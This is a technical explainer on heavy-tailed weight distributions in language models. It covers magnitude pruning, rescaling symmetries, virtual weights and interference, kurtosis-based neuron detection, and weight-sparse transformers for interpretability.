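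Wanda and pruning by size differ in more than their use of inputs. Wanda removes the same share of weights from every row, while pruning by size usually ranks all the weights in a matrix together. Kong and colleagues also measured the inputs on training text from WikiText-2, the same source as the test text. But neither advantage is likely to explain why Wanda's perplexity was 36 and that of pruning by size was 34,000.

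Very large weights still matter far more than small ones on average. In Llama-7B, removing the 7,000 largest weights other than the super weight raised the model's average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.07. In Llama 2 7B, removing the smaller half of the weights, more than three billion of them, raised it by 1.07. The increase per weight removed was therefore about 30,000 times as large for the largest weights. This is only a rough comparison, because the models differ and the effects of removing separate weights don't add up exactly.

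Size becomes a better guide if the remaining weights can adapt. Randrianantenaina and colleagues removed weights in 32 stages and trained about 1% of the model between stages. At each stage they multiplied each weight's size by the average size of its gradient to score it, because the product of a weight and its gradient approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. With this method, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 28.6 at 95% sparsity, compared with 9,558 when Wanda was used without retraining. The model was still badly damaged, and even at 90% sparsity its average accuracy on seven tasks was 38.8%, compared with 60.2% for the intact model.

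They also repeated the procedure on two smaller models using size alone:

| Model and sparsity | Size × gradient | Size alone |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, 50% | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, 90% | 36.0 | 58.0 |
| OPT-1.3B, 50% | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| OPT-1.3B, 90% | 54.6 | 118.3 |

With gradual retraining, choosing weights by size harms the model but no longer destroys it. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) also combine weights with gradients to find the parameters that most influence a model's behaviour.

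### When heavy tails make a network compressible

Heavy tails could make pruning easier, because they concentrate more of a matrix's total size in fewer weights. Barsbey and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Suppose someone keeps a fixed share of $n$ independent weights, largest first. The relative error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sum_{\text{removed}} w^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w^2}.$$

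If the weights have finite variance, $\varepsilon$ approaches a fixed positive value as $n$ grows. Keeping only the largest 10% of the weights gives an error of 56% of the matrix's squared size for Gaussian weights, 43% for a Student-t with $\nu = 5$ and 40% for a Laplace. Heavier tails generally reduce the error, but it remains large.

If the variance is infinite, the error shrinks towards zero in large matrices, however small the kept share. The removed weights are all below a cut-off, so the sum of their squares grows in proportion to $n$. With a tail index $\alpha$ below 2, the sum over all weights grows faster, roughly as $n^{2/\alpha}$, because the few largest weights dominate it. The error therefore falls as

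$$\varepsilon \propto n^{1-2/\alpha}.$$

This can be slow. At $\alpha = 1.7$, a matrix with a hundred times as many weights has an error a little less than half as large.

Barsbey and colleagues assume that the ratio of learning rate to batch size is high enough for SGD to produce very heavy tails, and that the network is wide enough for its weights to behave almost independently. Under these assumptions, they prove that the error from removing small weights, whole units or small singular values becomes arbitrarily small as the network grows. In their experiments, networks trained with a higher ratio had heavier tails and were easier to compress.

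The strict result is unlikely to apply to current language models, because AdamW limits how large a weight can become and most measurements of feed-forward matrices suggest finite variance. The milder claim, that a heavier tail leaves less of the total squared size in the small weights, doesn't need infinite variance. Randrianantenaina and colleagues provide a possible example. At 90% overall sparsity, their method kept 42% of the weights in an early down matrix of LLaMA-2-7B but only 0.1% of those in a late key matrix. Key matrices are among the least Gaussian in that model, which may make them easier to compress, or this particular attention layer may contribute little.

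A small error in the weights also does not always cause a small error in the output. The size of the output error depends on the inputs and on how later layers use the result, as the Llama 3.1 pruning results show.

### Changing the tails without changing the function

There is a more basic problem with treating size as importance. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. For a unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $a$,

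$$\frac{a}{c}\max\bigl(0,\;c\,w\cdot x + c\,b\bigr) = a\max\bigl(0,\;w\cdot x + b\bigr).$$

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a unit without a bias has inputs 1 and 2, incoming weights 0.1 and 0.2, and an outgoing weight of 0.3. Its sum is 0.5, and it contributes 0.15 to the next layer. With $c = 10$, the incoming weights become 1 and 2, the sum becomes 5, and the outgoing weight becomes 0.03, so the contribution is still 0.15.

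Rescaling some units can give a whole layer's weights a heavy tail. If a layer has 1,000 units, each with 1,000 Gaussian incoming weights of the same spread, rescaling ten of the units by $c = 10$ raises the excess kurtosis of the incoming matrix from 0 to more than 73. Those ten units then account for half of the sum of the matrix's squared weights and about three quarters of its largest 1% of weights. If the outgoing matrix was also Gaussian, its excess kurtosis rises only to 0.03. Pruning the incoming matrix by size would then mostly keep connections to the ten rescaled units, even though they are no more important than before.

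Rescaling can even produce infinite variance. If each unit gets its own random factor

$$c = \sqrt{\nu/\chi^2_\nu},$$

where $\chi^2_\nu$ is a chi-squared draw with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, the incoming weights follow a Student-t distribution with any $\nu$ one likes. The network is no easier to compress than it was with Gaussian weights. This doesn't contradict Barsbey and colleagues' theorem about the weights, because a small relative error in one matrix can still be a large error in the function when the outgoing weights compensate for its scale.

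The same rescaling works in Llama-7B as in Qwen's feed-forward layers. Multiplying row 7003 of the up matrix by 100 and dividing column 7003 of the down matrix by 100 would leave the output unchanged, apart from rounding. The super weight would then be 100 times smaller and would probably fall within the bulk of the distribution, but deleting it would do just as much damage. It would still stand out in its own column, since the whole column shrinks by the same factor.

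### Which normalisations remove the effect

For a network with one hidden layer, a simple fix is to divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Every rescaled version of the network then has the same weight matrices.

A weight between two hidden layers carries two arbitrary factors, one from the unit it feeds and one from the unit it comes from:

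$$W'_{ij} = \frac{c_i}{d_j}\,W_{ij}.$$

Normalising rows removes $c_i$ but not $d_j$. Normalising rows and columns in turn removes both if it is repeated until all the rows have the same length and all the columns have the same length. This also discards real differences in strength between units, so it is better for finding unusual connections than for finding important units.

Batch normalisation makes the size of a unit's incoming weights more arbitrary. It divides each unit's sum by the standard deviation of that sum over a batch of examples, so multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ has no effect even if the outgoing weights stay the same. Someone comparing the weights still has to normalise them for each unit.

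The better pruning scores need no separate correction for rescaling. If rescaling makes input $j$ larger by a factor $d_j$ and the weight $W_{ij}$ smaller by the same factor, Wanda's product of the two stays the same. Multiplying row $i$ by $c_i$ doesn't change which weights Wanda prunes, because it scales every score in the row equally and Wanda only compares weights within a row. The score that multiplies a weight's size by its gradient is also unchanged, because multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$.

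Training does not choose these factors at random, however. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have total squared size $A$ and its outgoing weights have $B$. A penalty on squared weights charges the rescaled unit in proportion to

$$c^2A + \frac{B}{c^2},$$

which is smallest when $c^4 = B/A$, the point where the two sides have equal squared size. Such a penalty therefore pushes each unit towards one particular scale. The tails of a trained matrix can still say something about how the network was trained, even though another network with the same function could have different tails.

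Rescaling also can't explain every unusual weight. Multiplying one row and one column by 10 makes the weight where they cross 100 times larger, so it stands out from the rest of both. Normalising rows and columns undoes this, so a weight that still stands out afterwards must be unusual for another reason. Rescaling can't explain Qwen's suppressed channels either, because their up rows and down columns are both small, and shrinking one by rescaling would enlarge the other.

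## Tails in the connections between learned features

A single stored weight may be the wrong unit to interpret, because most features are spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that represents something recognisable, such as Hebrew text or an open quotation mark. The usual explanation for this spread is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly.

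The connection between two features is then a sum over many weights. If one feature is the unit direction $a$ among a layer's inputs and another is the unit direction $b$ among its outputs, the strength of the connection is

$$c = b^{\mathsf T}Wa = \sum_{i,j} b_i\,W_{ij}\,a_j,$$

which interpretability researchers call a virtual weight. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, it combines about a million stored weights.

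Such sums can have much lighter tails than the stored weights. Suppose the stored weights are independent, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$. The virtual weight also has standard deviation $\sigma$, but its excess kurtosis is only $\kappa\sum_i b_i^4\sum_j a_j^4$, or about $9\kappa/n^2$ for random directions in $n$ dimensions. For Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the virtual weight's excess kurtosis is about 0.00005.

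Connections between learned features can also reveal structure that is hard to see in single weights. In the earlier worked example, the pattern $5uv^{\mathsf T}$ shifted each weight by only $0.16\sigma$. The connection from $v$ to $u$ has a strength of about 5, or $158\sigma$, because a million small shifts add up. Between two random directions, the pattern typically adds only about $0.16\sigma$, the same as for a single weight, so the strong connection is visible only to someone who already has the right directions.

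Researchers disagree about how often neurons are the wrong directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express activity as a combination of a few learned directions. Even if neurons are the right directions, the connection between neurons in different layers is still a sum over every coordinate of the residual stream.

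### A zero model for overlapping directions

The simplest virtual weights connect features directly through the residual stream. If one feature writes along a unit direction $a$ and a later one reads along a unit direction $b$, the virtual weight between them is $a \cdot b$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the natural null model, the directions are random.

Only the angle matters, so let $b$ point along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of $a$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $a$ add up to one and have equal averages, so each averages $1/d$ and the overlap has a standard deviation of

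$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

For $d = 1{,}024$ this is 1/32, or about 0.031. The density of the overlap $x$ is proportional to $(1-x^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, which is almost exactly Gaussian at this size.

About 14,100 features have 100 million pairs. The largest overlap should be near the threshold $t\sigma$ that one pair is expected to exceed:

$$2 \times 10^8\,(1-\Phi(t)) = 1.$$

This gives $t = 5.7$ and an overlap of about 0.18. The pairs are not fully independent, since each direction belongs to thousands of them, but *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the limiting distribution of the most extreme angles in such a set. The threshold rises slowly as features are added. With ten million features in the same 1,024 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.24. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional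 Random Matrices* (2011) shows that the form of the limiting distribution changes if the number of directions grows fast enough relative to the dimension.

Among 100 million pairs, an overlap of 0.3 is therefore not a chance result of random directions. It may still not be a useful connection, because learned features are rarely random directions:

- **A shared component.** If every feature has a component of 0.3 along one common direction, the average overlap is 0.09 instead of zero, a shift of almost $3\sigma$.
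- **Fewer effective dimensions.** If the features occupy only 100 of the 1,024 dimensions, $\sigma$ rises to 0.1. About 7% of pairs then exceed 0.18, which is seven million of the 100 million.
- **Related meanings.** Features for similar concepts may point in similar directions, so a large overlap can reflect similarity even if neither feature influences the other.

The second problem has a simple partial correction. If the directions have mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one, the variance of the overlap is $\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$, the sum of the squared entries of $C$, and the effective number of dimensions is $1/\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$. Even with this correction, a low local false discovery rate would not show that the network uses a connection, just as it would not show that the network uses a single weight.

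### Anthropic's toy model of interference

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied how to tell useful connections from accidental ones, using a model small enough that we can know which connections should exist. They call an apparent connection an interference weight if it arises only because feature directions overlap. They described this informal note as very preliminary.

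Their first model copies 100 input features through a bottleneck of 20 dimensions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b).$$

Each input is active 2% of the time. The 100 × 100 matrix $U = W^{\mathsf T}W$ holds the virtual weights. To copy its inputs, the model needs only the 100 diagonal weights, which connect each feature to itself.

Training cannot eliminate the other overlaps. For $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, the matrix of overlaps has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to $n$, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal shows that the mean squared overlap between different features is at least

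$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}.$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root mean square interference is at least 0.20, compared with 0.22 for random directions. If all the features keep unit length, training can do little more than rearrange the interference, for example by making more of it negative, since the ReLU removes negative outputs.

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One compares each virtual weight with its ideal value, roughly the value that training would give it in a larger model without the bottleneck, and counts the difference as interference. The other sets one virtual weight to zero and measures the change in the loss:

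$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij}=0) - L(U).$$

If removing a connection raises the loss, the connection was helping; otherwise, it is interference. In the comparison of detection methods, a weight counted as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

Retraining also distinguished real weights from interference weights. When Olah and colleagues trained a second model from a different random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model had produced a similar scatter plot for connections between features and output tokens, which suggests that real models have interference too.

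In this first model, the real weights mostly differed in size from the interference weights, so a size threshold would have separated them fairly well. The separation was less clear in the language model. For a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, the real and interference weights overlapped in size.

Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where $A$ is a sparse matrix of connections between different features. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and arranged the true connections in eight blocks, with about 10% of the entries in each block nonzero, giving roughly 200 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. Many of the real weights were no larger than the interference, so no size threshold could separate real weights from interference. The researchers had to choose the setup carefully,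 and they could not find one where everything they wanted to reproduce lasted until training converged.

The interference weights also need not look Gaussian. When each feature was active 25% of the time, fully trained models arranged features in pentagons, where any two features overlap by either 0.31 or −0.81. When features were very rare, the interference weights appeared to have an upper limit. In a model with two groups of correlated features, where the two groups never appeared together, weights between groups varied more than weights within a group and included very large negative values. In all these cases, the random-direction zero model would give the wrong tail.

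A virtual weight is also not always a sum of separate contributions. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding the weights required for each would give 4. This example from Olah and colleagues is a problem for any method that treats trained weights as real connections plus independent noise.

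Measuring the loss effect of every virtual weight takes too much computation for large models, since ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues tested four scores that take less computation: the size of the weight, its average contribution to the target feature, a version of that average that counts strongly active targets more, and how often the connection is active. They judged each score partly by how much of the total loss effect its selected weights captured, because missing a barely useful connection matters less than missing an important one.

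### The same test in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applied the loss test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs produced 331 million virtual weights.

The largest direct connection from the token "IN" was to the output token "utions". That pair never occurs in the training data, so this learned connection can only make predictions worse.

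The virtual weights from "IN" looked roughly normal. Their median size was about a third of the largest, compared with less than a fifth for 4,096 draws from a Gaussian centred on zero. Their tail is therefore lighter than a Gaussian's, unless the whole distribution is shifted away from zero. Some of these connections mattered thousands of times more than others, even though the weights had no heavy tail.

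Their importance varied so much because it depends on more than size. For a connection of strength $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, the study estimates the effect on the model's predictions as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,E[s^2\,p(1-p)].$$

This estimate, called effectiveness, resembles Wanda's pruning score but also depends on whether the target was plausible. Suppose one connection leads to a token with a probability of 10% and another, twice as strong, leads to a token with a probability of one in a million. The weaker connection is more than 20,000 times as effective. In the tiny model, effectiveness varied over about ten orders of magnitude and was roughly lognormally distributed.

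Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Sorting by effectiveness worked better:

| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first was far worse at every level. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

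The largest connections were sometimes informative. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, they went to the first bytes of Chinese characters and were very helpful. But for a feature that responded mostly to French word endings, they went to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful, so someone who inspected only the largest connections would have described that feature badly.

Removing interference still left a large number of connections. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% helped on average. The top 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total help, but keeping even 2% of all the virtual weights would leave about twice as many weights as the original transformer had parameters. The study suggests that better features would help more than a better way of ranking connections.

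### Kurtosis as a detector

Heavy tails can help to find the right directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used them in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) to test whether the individual coordinates of the residual stream are special. In principle they shouldn't be, because you can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the transformer's function.

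Their test assumes that the coordinates of a random direction look Gaussian. If every feature has a random direction, the activity at one token is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its coordinates should also look Gaussian and have an excess kurtosis of zero. In a 200-million-parameter model, the coordinates instead had very heavy tails. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values. After a random rotation, the excess kurtosis of the same activity was almost exactly zero.

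Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. With one shared rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the coordinates in which the layers computed. With a separate rotation for each layer, the tails largely disappeared from both. All these models performed about as well as the original. They suspect that Adam causes the heavy tails, because it scales updates separately along each stored coordinate, but they did not test another optimiser.

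This result weakens the case for treating a heavy tail as a sign of useful structure. The tail showed that training had favoured certain coordinates, but the model could work without it. The absence of a heavy tail is also inconclusive, because the coordinates could look Gaussian if the features' own activity were Gaussian, as Elhage and colleagues note. They measured activity rather than weights, but the same argument applies to any vector built from random directions.

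Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used kurtosis to sort neurons by their connections to the vocabulary. For each neuron, they multiplied its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token:

$$z = W_U\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

The vector $z$ gives the neuron's approximate direct effect on every token. If a neuron strongly affects a small group of tokens and has little effect on the rest, $z$ has heavy tails. For example, if 100 of 50,000 tokens have effects of 10 and the rest follow a standard Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is about 13. The sign of the skewness shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the group. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

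These neurons became common after about the middle of GPT2-medium, and suppressing neurons dominated at the very end. The pattern was consistent across five models trained from different seeds, and five Pythia models gave similar results. GPT2-medium has 1,024 residual dimensions, so under the null model derived above, a neuron's largest overlap with 50,000 random token directions would be about 0.13.

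Some other kinds of useful neuron do not have high kurtosis. Some neurons promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, which gives their token effects a two-humped distribution and can make the excess kurtosis negative. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron with unusually large output weights but the smallest variation in token effects of any neuron in the model. Neither its kurtosis nor its largest token effect would have made it stand out, but it changed the model's confidence through the final normalisation step, which rescales all token scores together.

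Later studies have used the measure to choose examples and to search for features. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) selected most of its case studies in OLMo-7B by high vocabulary kurtosis, because such neurons are easier to interpret. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested whether kurtosis identifies neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

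That difference is clear but too small to identify concept neurons reliably. Suppose 1% of neurons in Llama-2-7B encode a known concept. Selecting the top 10% by kurtosis would find half of them, but those neurons would make up only about 5% of the selection. Some of the others could encode concepts that nobody has catalogued yet, so 5% is a lower bound on the interpretable share.

Avrahamy and colleagues also used kurtosis to split neurons that combine several concepts. Starting from a neuron's weight vector $w$, their method searches for a nearby direction $v$ that minimises

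$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vW_U^{\mathsf T})\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v,w).$$

The first part rewards heavy-tailed effects on the vocabulary, the second keeps the result close to the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. After each search, the method masks the tokens responsible for the tail and searches again. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 46% to 71% of the resulting descriptions correctly predicted which text would activate the neuron more strongly, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders.

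High kurtosis alone did not produce this result. FastICA, an older method that also searches for non-Gaussian directions, performed no better than chance. The researchers also had to exclude "glitch tokens", which are rarely trained and have extreme vectors. Otherwise the search picked directions whose heavy tails came from these oddities of the vocabulary instead of the neuron, and which did not represent a useful concept.

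### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network whose individual weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every AdamW update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights at the start of training to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. In a Gaussian matrix, keeping the largest one in 1,000 would leave only weights beyond about $3.3\sigma$.

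For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of units and connections, or circuit, that could do the task. They froze every other unit at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error.

One circuit chose the correct quotation mark to close a string, using 12 nodes and nine connections:

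1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single quotes from double quotes.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

The main components had only 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belonged to this circuit. Other circuits were less separate. The six main channels in a circuit that counted the depth of nested lists had 283 connections to the rest of the model, which would make the circuit hard to trace without knowing the task. This circuit averaged a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in similarly capable dense ones.

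Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size worsens its predictions. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

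The small circuits may also misdescribe the models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the smaller circuits on two language tasks, with weaker results on a third. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the full model to have learned this task. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Drori mostly set removed units to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. His results count against the search method, and he does not extend them to sparse training itself.

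In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided that search by testing weights one at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text and keep working on new text.

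| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most use only one or two tokens. Even so, the difference between the two story models is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret.

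### From sparse models back to dense ones

These results give little support for interpreting an ordinary dense network from its largest weights. In a sparse model, every training step deletes the small weights, so the network learns to work with only the large ones. A dense network is trained with all its weights, and removing most of the small ones afterward usually breaks it.

Gao and colleagues' attempt to connect sparse and dense models also suggests that the useful units in a dense network are directions. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translated activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation-mark type and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar intervention on a task about colons had a weaker effect. The single sparse channel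 corresponded to a direction across the dense model's activity, which the researchers could find only with the learned map. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also looks for new units in dense models, by factorising their weight matrices into sparse ones.

Pythia-70m's most extreme weights may still be interpretable despite its low score. Judging by their standard errors, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled about 1,300 weights at random. Even if one weight in 24,000 were extreme, as the kurtosis of Pythia-70m's most extreme block suggests, a sample of that size would probably contain none. The 0.4% score therefore describes weights from the body of the distribution. Running the same test on every weight beyond $6\sigma$ would show whether the tail is easier to interpret.
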